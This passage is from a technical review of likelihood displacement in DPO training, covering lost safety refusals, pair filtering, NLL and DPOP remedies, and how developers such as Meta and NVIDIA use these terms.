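All three remedies prevented the loss of refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. The chosen responses still became far less likely when the models were trained on the filtered data, but since these models refused more often, much of the lost probability must have gone to other refusals. The displacement that remained after filtering was therefore mostly benign. A developer who judged the four runs by the chosen responses' log-probability would have rejected the filtered run,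 even though it led to more refusals than the run with the SFT term.

Filtering worked about as well when it kept up to 15% of the training pairs as when it kept 5%, but refusal rates fell again when it kept more. If the test set had 65 requests, as it apparently did in Luo and colleagues' Gemma experiment, the training set had around 370 pairs and the 5% filter kept about 18. A few pairs that clearly contrasted refusing with complying apparently worked better than hundreds that compared similar responses.

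Pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest CHES scores. A simpler filter could use the judge's existing labels to keep only these mixed pairs. Comparing this filter with the CHES filter would show whether the CHES score adds anything beyond the labels in this setting.

The comparison also counts only refusals of unsafe requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which also selects a small subset of safety pairs, checks for this with 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. The same check would strengthen the case for CHES filtering.

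### Are a model's own responses the problem?

Despite the success of the gold data, *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for training on pairs written by the model itself. (A different Wang and colleagues developed endpoint probing.) Wang, Chen and colleagues trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying only where the responses came from. They then counted how many of 100 AdvBench requests got a response that GPT-4o gave the worst possible harmfulness score. The table shows three of the models.

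| Chosen from | Rejected from | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The model itself | 16% | 3% | 29% |
| Original dataset | Original dataset | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | The model itself | 56% | 52% | 66% |
| Original dataset | The model itself | 64% | 56% | 68% |

Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate of harmful responses for all six models. Razin and colleagues paired two random samples, whereas here a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses to each prompt, which should give clearer contrasts. The models had also just come from SFT, so they may have refused less consistently than finished chat models. Both experiments are consistent with the idea that the contrast between the responses in a pair matters more than their source.

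Too much contrast may also be harmful. Wang and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could tell GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly. DPO's loss on these pairs dropped to nearly zero within a few steps, but the trained models were less safe. The researchers suspect that the models learned superficial differences in style. The safest models came from pairs that the classifier could separate moderately well. Matching the responses' lengths, removing formatting quirks or matching their relevance to the prompt had little effect or made the models less safe, so it remains unclear which differences the models relied on. The experiment didn't track likelihoods, so it's also unclear whether displacement played a part.

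### When the unsafe response becomes more likely

Training on a safety pair can also fail in the opposite way, as Yuan and colleagues warn, if both responses become more likely and the rejected one is unsafe. If the probability of a refusal rises from 0.10 to 0.60 and that of a harmful answer rises from 0.01 to 0.03, the loss (with β = 1) falls from 0.693 to 0.405. The model refuses far more often, but it is also three times as likely to give that harmful answer. For a request that thousands of people might make, the increase in harmful answers could matter more than the increase in refusals.

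A DPO update can make the rejected response more likely only if the chosen response has the longer gradient. This could plausibly happen when the chosen response is another model's refusal and the rejected response is the trained model's own harmful answer, because the refusal probably contains more tokens to which the trained model assigns low probability. Wang and colleagues trained their least safe models on roughly this kind of pair. Tracking the rejected responses' log-probabilities would show whether they had risen.

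### Later evidence

Few later experiments test for the loss of refusals that Razin and colleagues found. In the closest one, Luo and colleagues' Gemma experiment, refusals fell after DPO and rose with CHES filtering, as in the original. However, the fall was much smaller, apparently only one test request, which is too few to confirm a drop.

The strongest counterexample, which covers newer and larger models, shows that displacement can accompany an increase in refusals. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with safety labels for each response. They tested the models on four sets of harmful requests, including SORRY-Bench. Overall, DPO made the models much safer, but they also began refusing many harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the only model whose likelihood curve they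 show, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell markedly.

Two differences from the original experiment could explain the opposite result. The pairs contrasted safe responses with unsafe ones, and the models started from base versions with only general instruction training, so they refused less often before DPO. Low rates of harmful output can also be misleading. With β at 0.01, DPO damaged Llama 3.1 8B's answers so badly that Cherednichenko and Klypa considered its safety score uninformative.

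*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) reports mixed results in Arabic for models that were first taught to refuse harmful requests with SFT, then trained with DPO. The table gives refusal rates before and after DPO for the four models measured directly.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |
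| Qwen2.5 3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |

Zbib and colleagues found that three models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. The most likely reason is that half of the preference pairs were for harmless requests, with a helpful answer preferred to a refusal, so training on them directly made refusals less likely. Displacement may also have contributed, but the study did not measure the likelihood of the chosen responses, so its results can't separate the two causes.

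Refusals can also get worse without becoming rarer. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that models trained to refuse in Hausa still refused every harmful test request after DPO, and made fewer unnecessary refusals. But 94–95% of their refusals were rated low quality. After SFT alone, 32% or 45% of responses to harmful requests, depending on the training data, had been rated medium or high. The paper attributes the drop in quality to DPO's relative objective, which does not reward fluent Hausa. If probability did move from fluent refusals to clumsy ones, the displacement would fall somewhere between benign and catastrophic, and counting refusals would not detect it.

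*MCP Safety Training* (2025) reports that after DPO on 4,410 pairs, most of the small models tested refused more attacks that exploit their access to external tools. But their refusal rates remained low, so this is only a modest counterexample.

There is even less evidence for vision-language models. *ACPO* (2026) proposes a remedy for displacement in InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but tests it on hallucination, meaning descriptions of things that aren't in the image. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) compares DPO with other training methods on refusals, but the refused questions are ones that can't be answered from the image. Neither experiment shows whether displacement makes these models comply with unsafe requests.

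The drop that Razin and colleagues measured is large, but it comes from two small models, one benchmark and a dataset of only unsafe requests. They don't claim that DPO always causes such a drop, and they note that developers have used it successfully to align many models. The risk seems greatest when a model generates its own safety data and already refuses reliably. The more consistently it refuses, the more of its pairs will contain two refusals, so stronger models could be more at risk unless developers filter the pairs. Testing this would require repeating the experiment on a current model that refuses nearly every request in the benchmark.

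## Whether a falling chosen likelihood harms the model

Losing refusals is plainly harmful, but researchers disagree about whether displacement usually makes a model worse. Many treat it as a defect to remove. Cho and colleagues object to it because it moves probability to responses nobody has judged. Chen and colleagues, who derived the disentanglement band, say a natural goal after SFT is to make the rejected response less likely without making the chosen one less likely, but that this isn't always the best outcome.

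The opposing view is that a fall can be harmless because the chosen response is only one of many good answers. Suppose a model divides its probability equally among 10 good answers to a prompt, and training spreads it equally over 100, including the original 10. The log-probability of each original answer falls by 2.3, but if all 100 are equally good, the model's answers are as good as before. Users will almost never see the exact text of a long chosen response, so a fall in its probability matters only if similar texts also become less likely.

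DPO also seems to do little damage to general abilities. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on mathematics problems and tested it on three general reasoning benchmarks. The average score was 59.30% before training and 59.24% after DPO. But Li didn't track the likelihood of the chosen responses, so the result doesn't show that displacement is harmless.

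### Likelihood and win probability

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested directly whether models do better when the chosen responses stay likely. They trained two instruction-tuned models from Cohere, Command R 7B and 35B, with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. The hinge loss stops widening the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected responses once the chosen one is sufficiently more likely, and includes a term that helps keep the chosen response likely. For each loss, they tried six values of its main setting, such as β for DPO. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback and a private collection of more than 100,000 pairs covering several languages, code, safety and tool use.

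During training, they recorded the average log-probability per token of chosen responses in held-out pairs. They also had the models answer 433 prompts, and a reward model scored the answers alongside those of competitors such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The win probability is

σ(score of the trained model's answer − score of the competitor's answer)

The models with the highest chosen likelihood did not have the highest win probability. A quadratic curve fitted the UltraFeedback results better than a straight line, with a root-mean-square error 24.42% lower for the 7B model and 25.78% lower for the 35B model. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, because a line is a special case of it, but the reduction here is large: one extra parameter removed more than 40% of the squared error.

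Shi and colleagues also plotted win probability against the likelihoods of both responses. The best models were often in the middle of the plot, not at the edge where the chosen response is likely and the rejected one unlikely, which suggests that this combination isn't ideal. Answer length doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since its correlation with chosen likelihood was weak and not statistically significant for either model.

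Performance peaked at an intermediate chosen likelihood, which partly supports both sides. Some models that gave the chosen responses a lower likelihood did better, but those in which it fell furthest did worse.

### Factual recall and diversity

Shi and colleagues explain the peak as a trade-off. Models with a higher chosen likelihood did better on two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Models with a lower chosen likelihood used a wider variety of phrases across their answers, measured by counting distinct sequences of one to five words. Shi and colleagues argue that some variety helps a model handle unfamiliar prompts, but too much makes its answers worse.

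The factual scores depend partly on style. The main metric, F1, combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that the model includes. When asked where Dakar is, one model answered "Senegal" and scored 100%. Another gave a correct two-sentence description and scored 8.7%, because only one of its 22 words (not counting articles) matched. Shi and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4o judge whether the answers to Natural Questions were correct. These scores were higher, but models with a higher chosen likelihood still did better, so short answers don't fully explain the link.

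The evidence that variety improves the answers is weaker. Variety and win probability both rose early in training, but the models were also learning the preferences at that stage, which could have raised the win probability by itself.

### Two warning signs

Since some decline in likelihood seems acceptable, developers need to know when it has gone too far. Shi and colleagues propose two signs, both based on the ten most likely next tokens. The first is a fall in their entropy,

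H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

which is high when the probability is spread evenly over the tokens and low when one token dominates. In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy usually rose at first and later fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability.

In a simplified case with only two tokens, training makes the next token of the chosen response steadily less likely.

| Chosen response's token | Alternative token | Entropy | More likely token |
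|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.47 | Chosen response's |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.88 | Chosen response's |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Neither |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.88 | Alternative |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.47 | Alternative |

Entropy peaks exactly when the alternative overtakes the chosen response's token. Until then, a model that always writes the most likely token produces the same text, even though the chosen token's log-probability has been falling. After that, it writes the alternative. This may be why a substantial fall in likelihood can do no visible harm at first.

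Entropy alone can't distinguish the first row from the last, and it also falls when a model becomes more confident in good tokens. A drop in entropy is a warning only if the chosen response is losing probability at the same time. The drop also fits the squeezing effect.

The second sign is a fall in the total probability of the top ten tokens. If that total drops from 0.99 to 0.90, a 200-token answer sampled from the full distribution will contain about 20 tokens from outside the top ten instead of 2. Shi and colleagues warn that this can make a model mix languages within an answer. They saw the total fall with the hinge loss on UltraFeedback, where entropy kept rising while performance declined, but not in their runs on the private dataset. The entropy sign therefore has broader support, though relying on it alone can miss this kind of failure. Shi and colleagues suggest using the signs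 to decide when to stop training or to adjust an NLL term.

### Improvement while both responses fall

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, observed a model improving while both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. They trained Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, in several rounds. In each round, the latest model became the new reference and wrote new responses, and a reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Their loss, α-DPO, multiplies the reference model's part of the margin by 1 + α, so that pairs that the reference model already ranks the same way as the reward model get a larger target margin.

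The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell under α-DPO, yet performance improved. Shen and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the model's output was changing. That is plausible for pairs the model generated itself because, by the KL argument, a model's old output must become less likely on average whenever the model changes, even if the new output is better.

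AIPO nevertheless adds an NLL term to α-DPO, out of concern that rapid changes could make training unstable. The term largely stopped the decline in chosen likelihood, and AIPO did better than α-DPO at the same answer length. Adding the same term to ordinary DPO made little difference. Displacement and improvement can occur together, but the model might have improved more without the displacement.

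### What the correlations leave open

The results that Shi and colleagues plotted come from different losses, settings and stages of training. A smaller β tends to lower the chosen response's likelihood, but it also changes the model's style, its accuracy and the likelihood of all its other possible responses. Longer training and a higher learning rate do the same. The peak in win probability may therefore mark the best overall amount of training, with the chosen likelihood only reflecting how much training has changed the model.

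The learning rates make this explanation more plausible. Shi and colleagues used peak rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, at least ten times the highest rate in Razin and colleagues' displacement experiments. In some DPO and IPO runs, win probability declined after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through one pass over UltraFeedback. At a lower learning rate, it might never have started to decline.

β can affect ability in complicated ways. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three families of 7B models with many values of β. Mistral 7B did well on logic tests only in a narrow range around 0.01. In Llama 2 7B, the DPO margin and performance on logic had a correlation of −0.91. Models that had trained with a high β also lost abilities that they didn't regain when β was reduced, so two models with the same final settings can differ because of how they got there.

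Shi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of likelihood by keeping β fixed and varying the weight of an NLL term. Performance barely changed when the term barely changed the chosen likelihood, and it did not reliably improve when the term raised that likelihood. But an NLL term also adds ordinary SFT, so even this experiment changes more than the likelihood.

### More controlled comparisons

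Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR with DPO and, separately, with SquaredPO, their loss designed to resist displacement, using the same hyperparameters. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's summaries of 512 posts with those of the original model.

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

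After one epoch, SquaredPO had lowered the probability of the chosen responses less than DPO had, but this brought no benefit. The two models also scored nearly the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, another test of chat ability. After four epochs, DPO had made the summaries much worse, while SquaredPO had not.

An unchanged model would win about 50% of these comparisons, so SquaredPO prevented damage without improving the summaries much. This may be partly because it changes the model less overall. SquaredPO effectively raises β for any response that loses probability, including the rejected one, so a smaller fall in the rejected response's probability is enough to reduce the loss sufficiently. We can't tell from this comparison whether the model stayed good because the chosen responses stayed likely or because training had less effect.

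Chen and colleagues compared seven losses with and without a correction that keeps the two gradient weights near the middle of the disentanglement band. On Qwen2.5 7B, the correction raised DPO's average score on six benchmarks from 44.80 to 45.28, and changes for the other losses ranged from −0.05 to +1.33. On Mistral 7B, it barely changed the scores for most losses but raised DPO's average from 24.26 to 36.44.

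The detailed scores make the large gain less convincing. Without the correction, the DPO model scored 22.70 on ARC, a science test whose questions usually have four options, and 11.66 on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten. Both scores are about what guessing would give. Yet the model scored 37.60 on GSM8K, almost the same as with the correction. A second model, trained with the DDRO loss, had exactly the same scores as the first on ARC, MMLU-Pro and a third benchmark. Gradual damage from two different losses is unlikely to produce identical scores, so a numerical failure in training or testing seems more likely. The correction may have prevented that failure, but this would be little evidence of how ordinary displacement affects a model.

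### Tasks with few correct outputs

*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that ranking responses is not enough for reasoning, because a solution has to be correct and not just better than another, as in creative writing. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* cites four earlier papers that found DPO tends to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning. Pang and colleagues' GSM8K experiment fits this view, since their NLL term raised both the likelihood of correct solutions and the model's accuracy.

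A problem with one correct answer usually has many valid written solutions, so the likelihood of one solution can fall while the total probability of all correct solutions rises. Only the total determines how often the model is right, and developers can estimate it by sampling many solutions and checking the answers. In the Baichuan2 experiments, the best results came from the two runs in which the chosen solutions became slightly less likely.

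Li compared 20 preference losses on GSM8K, with five runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B for each. Four of them, ORPO (53.89%), DPOP (53.62%), Cal-DPO (52.16%) and CPO (51.43%), include some form of support for the chosen response and scored higher than DPO (49.76%). None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains. But even ORPO's 4-point advantage was too small for the test to detect, so a useful gain is still possible. Support for the chosen response may not explain the higher scores either, because IPO lacks it and scored 52.36%.

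The results also depend on model size. In a separate set of runs at 1.5 billion parameters, SFT, which directly makes correct solutions more likely, scored 54.36% and DPO scored 49.08%. At 7 billion parameters, DPO did better, with 83.85% to SFT's 76.42%.

An exact output format allows fewer acceptable alternatives. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026; not the Yuan who studied gradient entanglement) trained Qwen3.5-4B on preference pairs about financial filings, using a length-normalised DPO loss with an SFT term. Yuan then tested the model on three tasks: extracting fields from a document, calling a tool in JSON format, and routing a question by writing one of five labels. The table gives averages over eight runs.

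| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in log-probability per token of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.15 |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −1.04 |
| Routing labels | 93.75% | 63.59% | −1.47 |

The chosen responses in the training pairs stayed about as likely as before, and at least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected ones less likely. But the model lost 30 points on routing, where it picked wrong labels or produced plausible new ones. A stable likelihood for the chosen responses therefore doesn't guarantee that correct answers to other prompts stay likely.

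Correct answers lost nearly as much log-probability in JSON calls as in routing, but accuracy fell far less for JSON calls. Part of this mismatch may come from the measurements, because Yuan tested accuracy with 4-bit weights and likelihood with 16-bit weights. Measured with 4-bit weights, and from step 20 instead of from the beginning, log-probability fell by 0.008, 0.22 and 1.59, which is much closer to the pattern in accuracy. The study had no run without the SFT term, so it can't show whether displacement of the chosen responses would have made the losses worse.

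Code falls between these cases. Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, but one wrong token can break any of them. Li did not test code, and Shi and colleagues included code prompts but did not report separate results for them.

In distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger one. If the chosen responses are random samples from the stronger model, then

average chosen log-probability = −(entropy of the stronger model) − KL(stronger model‖trained model)

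where the entropy is that of whole responses. It doesn't change during training, so if the average on fresh samples falls by 10, the divergence from the stronger model has grown by exactly 10. By this measure, displacement is a failure to imitate. But DPO can also use a stronger model's responses only to teach what makes an answer better, as the pairs for Olmo 3 do by contrasting a large model with a small one. The trained model can then improve without becoming more likely to write the stronger model's exact words.

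### When each view holds

A falling chosen likelihood is most likely to be harmless in short training runs on open-ended prompts, especially if the chosen responses are ordinary samples from the model itself. The model can then replace them with other answers that are as good or better. Rising entropy over the top tokens is reassuring as long as their total probability isn't shrinking. Having many acceptable answers isn't enough, though. There are also many ways to word a refusal, and Razin and colleagues' models still moved from refusing to complying.

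A fall in the likelihood of chosen responses is more likely to be a defect when the task requires a particular fact, label or format, or when training is meant to imitate those responses. It also becomes more concerning as training repeats the same data, as in the four-epoch DPO run. In mathematics and code, a rise or fall in the likelihood of one chosen solution is a poor guide to whether the model has improved, and developers learn more from how often sampled solutions are correct.

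## Adding a term that holds up the chosen likelihood

If DPO makes the chosen response less likely, the simplest remedy is to reward the model directly for keeping it likely. Developers do this by adding the SFT loss on the chosen response, also called the NLL term, to the DPO loss. This adds negligible computation. For Cho and colleagues, training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on UltraFeedback took 6 hours 12 minutes with the term and 6 hours 10 minutes without it.

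### The combined loss

With a weight α on the NLL term, the loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ(β × margin) − α × ln π(y⁺|x)

The new term involves only the chosen response, so the gradient becomes

∇loss = −(w + α) × g⁺ + w × g⁻

where w is still β × σ(−β × margin), and g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The weight on the rejected response's gradient is the same as in DPO. One training step now gives

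change in ln p ≈ η × [(w + α) × ‖g⁺‖² − w × g⁺·g⁻]

so the chosen response stops losing probability once

α ≥ w × (g⁺·g⁻ / ‖g⁺‖² − 1)

In the earlier example, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the bracket equals 0.25. With β at 0.1, w starts at 0.05, so an α of 0.0125 is enough to hold the chosen response's likelihood steady at the first step.

As with CPO, the balance then shifts because w shrinks and α doesn't. The table uses the same gradients with a smaller α of 0.005 and gives changes in units of η.

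| Margin | w | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | −0.030 | −0.175 |
| 20 | 0.012 | +0.008 | −0.023 |
| 30 | 0.005 | +0.015 | +0.006 |
| 41 | 0.002 | +0.018 | +0.018 |

At first the NLL term is too weak, and both responses become less likely. At a margin of 20, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. By 30, the NLL term is also making the rejected response more likely, because the two gradients overlap. At about 41, both log-likelihoods rise equally fast and the margin stops growing. Real gradients change during training, so the exact margins would differ in practice.

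### The weight as the price of a constraint

The NLL term can also be derived from a constraint. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, consider minimising the DPO loss while keeping the average log-probability of the chosen responses at or above some floor c. (They are a different group from the two Wangs who studied endpoint probing and safety data.) The standard way to solve such a problem is to move the constraint into the objective:

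DPO loss + α × (c − average ln π(y⁺|x))

Since α × c is a constant, this has the same gradient as DPO with an NLL term. At the solution, raising the floor by one unit of log-probability increases the DPO loss by about α, the weight on the NLL term.

In practice, developers fix the term's weight, α, and accept whatever floor on the average likelihood of the chosen responses results. If the average would stay above the floor without the term, α should be zero, but a fixed α keeps pushing the likelihood up. To hold a particular floor, developers would have to raise α whenever the average fell below it and lower α again afterwards. Individual chosen responses can still become much less likely, because the floor applies only to the average.

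One experiment in the same paper shows why a floor can be useful. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to pick random integers evenly from a requested range. They labeled evenly distributed groups of numbers as preferred over uneven groups, so no single number was better than another. Without an NLL term, the model tended to produce numbers outside the range, apparently because pushing down valid numbers had moved probability to invalid ones. For DPO, they gave the NLL term a weight of only 0.001. They left the term out when they used DPO to train a model to write fiction, a task with far more acceptable outputs.

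### The experiment that made the term common

The best evidence for the NLL term comes from Pang and colleagues. In their GSM8K experiments, the likelihood of the chosen solutions fell under plain DPO and rose with the term added. Their full method repeats the training in rounds, and in each round the latest model generates new solutions and serves as the reference.

They repeated the experiment on ARC-Challenge and on MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows accuracy on the test questions for Llama-2-70B-chat.

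| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with NLL term, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO with NLL term, last round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

On GSM8K, the NLL term raised accuracy by 11.3 percentage points in the first round. Running SFT, which uses the same NLL loss, and then DPO did worse than either alone, so it matters that training on the chosen solutions continues during DPO. A weakness of SFT alone is that it also made the rejected solutions more likely.

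The log-probability curves explain only part of the gain. Under plain DPO, the chosen solutions' log-probabilities fell on GSM8K but barely rose on ARC-Challenge and MATH, where they rose noticeably with the NLL term. Even without a fall on MATH, plain DPO failed to improve accuracy there, while the combined loss improved it. The NLL term therefore seems to do more than prevent displacement. It also trains the model on correct solutions, which is useful even in SFT alone.

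Pang and colleagues generated most of their pairs with the model itself, and they say it's unclear whether the NLL term is needed for responses from other models. They also tested only tasks with a clearly correct answer, so they leave open how the method would perform on general instructions.

### Use in published recipes

Large developers adopted the term in 2024. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), from NVIDIA, reports that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses fell consistently during DPO, even when the chosen responses were of high quality. Long training also tended to improve one benchmark while making others worse. NVIDIA added an SFT loss to keep the model close to the preference data, most of which the reference model had not generated.

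*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the Llama 3.1 family, gives the NLL term a weight of 0.2. According to the report, the term is meant to preserve the desired formatting and keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely. Meta also excluded formatting tokens, such as the one that ends a response, from the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both the chosen and rejected responses, and training on them could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly.

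The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), on a family of models from China Telecom, keeps both measures. It gives the term the same weight of 0.2, with β at 0.1, and masks the tokens that end a response. It calls the term crucial for performance, but in nearly the same words as Pang and colleagues, whom it cites, so this may not be an independent finding. One recipe also isn't enough to tell how common the term still is. Two papers from 2026, on MixDPO and HyPO, use it as a baseline.

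The weights in these recipes are hard to compare. Pang and colleagues use a weight of 1 but divide the NLL term by response length. For a 200-token solution, this amounts to an α of 0.005, the value in the first table. If Meta and China Telecom also average over tokens, their 0.2 amounts to 0.001 at the same length. Nemotron's weights, between 0.00001 and 0.001, look tiny, but its β was also unusually small, between 0.0003 and 0.003. The effective weight matters only relative to w, which depends on β, response length and the stage of training.

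### DPOP, a one-sided penalty

An NLL term pushes the chosen response up even if its likelihood is already well above where it started. DPO-Positive, or DPOP, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Cho and colleagues give its loss as

loss = −ln σ(β × [margin − λ × max(0, −chosen log-ratio)])

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shi and colleagues print a different penalty, max(0, ln(π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x))), which compares the chosen response with the rejected one and contains no λ. This is probably a mistake. They describe the penalty as keeping the chosen response likely relative to the reference model, but their formula doesn't include the reference model. It would also penalise the model for ranking the pair correctly. The version from Cho and colleagues does what both papers describe.

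(A different method has the same abbreviation. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also calls its loss DPOP, but penalises the response that the reference model produces when it always picks the most likely token.)

In the report's first worked example, the DPO loss fell to 0.095 even though the chosen response became half as likely. With λ at 5, the DPOP loss for the same outcome is 1.435, which is higher than the loss before training. In the example's other outcome, the chosen response becomes twice as likely, and DPOP and DPO have the same loss.

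The penalty multiplies the weight on the chosen response's gradient by 1 + λ whenever that response's log-ratio is negative. If λ is 5, the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight is 6 when the log-ratio is negative and 1 otherwise. In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9, a ratio of 1 makes the chosen response less likely and a ratio of 6 makes it more likely. Training should then hold the chosen response close to its reference probability while the rejected response keeps falling. A toy experiment by Cho and colleagues shows this pattern. For one prompt, the chosen response ended with almost exactly its probability under the reference model.

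Cho and colleagues object that DPOP still lets the loss approach zero if the rejected response becomes unlikely enough. In the worked example, the loss can still fall to 0.095 while the chosen response's probability stays at 0.20, if the rejected response's probability falls to 0.00016 instead of 0.005. Over a long response, this extra drop is small, so DPOP discourages displacement without ruling it out. DPOP also does not constrain responses outside the pair, and in the toy experiment it failed to suppress some of them.

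### When the NLL term takes over

Cho and colleagues object to the NLL term mainly because it comes to dominate training. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, it contributes at least ten times as much to the chosen response's gradient as DPO does, and the imbalance grows as w shrinks. They also mapped the combined loss for a single pair. With α at 0.01 or 0.1, the map looked much like DPO's. At 1 it favoured a likely chosen response, and at 10 it became extreme.

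The factor of ten applies only if the NLL term sums over tokens. With the length-normalised version that Pang and colleagues used, DPO's contribution is initially ten times larger than the NLL term's for a 200-token response, and the two become equal at a margin of about 29. The map is similarly limited because it treats each response as a single outcome with a probability of 0.40 or 0.10. The advice to set α near 1 therefore doesn't apply directly to long responses.

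The risk of overfitting doesn't depend on how the term is scaled. For a single pair, any positive weight α puts the minimum of the combined loss at the same point, where the chosen response has probability 1 and the rejected one has probability 0. A model that reached this point would always answer the prompt with the chosen response. The weight affects only how training approaches the minimum.

When Cho and colleagues trained models for 100 epochs on a small part of UltraFeedback, the chosen responses approached a probability of 1 with the NLL term. But the average KL divergence from the reference model reached 347, almost as high as with DPO (372) and well above DPOP's 240. Asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the model trained with the NLL term produced a long string of meaningless fractions. The DPO model repeated the equation over and over, and the DPOP model gave a wrong answer in normal sentences.

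Few developers would train this way. The learning rate was also 50 to 100 times higher than in the paper's main experiments, which ran for at most three epochs and showed no such collapse. The table gives scores on GSM8K and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a required word count.

| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
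| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with NLL term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |

Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and most of the differences are too small to mean much. With the NLL term, the model solved about seven fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems. But the table does show that adding the term doesn't always produce the large gain that Pang and colleagues found. Cho and colleagues took their mathematics pairs from an existing dataset, and Pang and colleagues were unsure that the term was needed in that case.

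Their run also suggests that the added term takes time to dominate. The run lasted at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs, or about one and a half passes over the data, and the rejected solutions were still losing probability. A developer who wants to train for longer could reduce α as w shrinks to keep the ratio between the two gradient weights roughly constant.

### Mediocre chosen responses

The NLL term trains the model to imitate the chosen response, even if it was only the less bad of two poor answers. This was a minor problem for Pang and colleagues because every chosen solution had a correct final answer. Some of the reasoning was probably still wrong, since a guess on a four-option ARC question is right a quarter of the time.

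NVIDIA's developers dealt with the problem by filtering. Where no correct answer was available, they used a reward model to select pairs with high-quality chosen responses, which left 160,000 examples. In the next stage they used a different preference loss, filtered 300,000 examples less strictly, and fixed the SFT weight at 0.00001, the bottom of the earlier range. The filter shows that they took the risk seriously, but not how much harm mediocre responses would have done.

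Filtering out whole pairs can also discard useful training data, because the model can still learn from a comparison between two mediocre responses. A developer could instead keep every pair in the DPO loss and apply the NLL term only to the chosen responses that are good.

### Higher likelihood without better answers

On open-ended prompts, the term has brought little or no improvement. In their HyPO paper, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried five weights from 0.01 to 0.5 with Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. The best weight, 0.03, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1%, but the raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. The share of pairs that the model ranked correctly rose only from 55.9% to 56.3%.

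Even the small gain may be overstated, because Yuan and colleagues chose the weight by its score on the same benchmark. They tried no weight above 0.5 because at that weight the SFT term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. That implies an SFT loss of about 1.4, which is plausible as an average per token but far too low for a whole response. If the loss was averaged this way, a weight of 0.03 adds very little to the chosen response's gradient. Larger weights should have held up the chosen response's likelihood better, but none of them improved the score.

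The MixDPO comparison and the experiments by Shi and colleagues both suggest that the term does not reliably help, but it did help in the refusal experiment, where displacement had done clear damage.

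## Weakening or rebalancing the push on the rejected response

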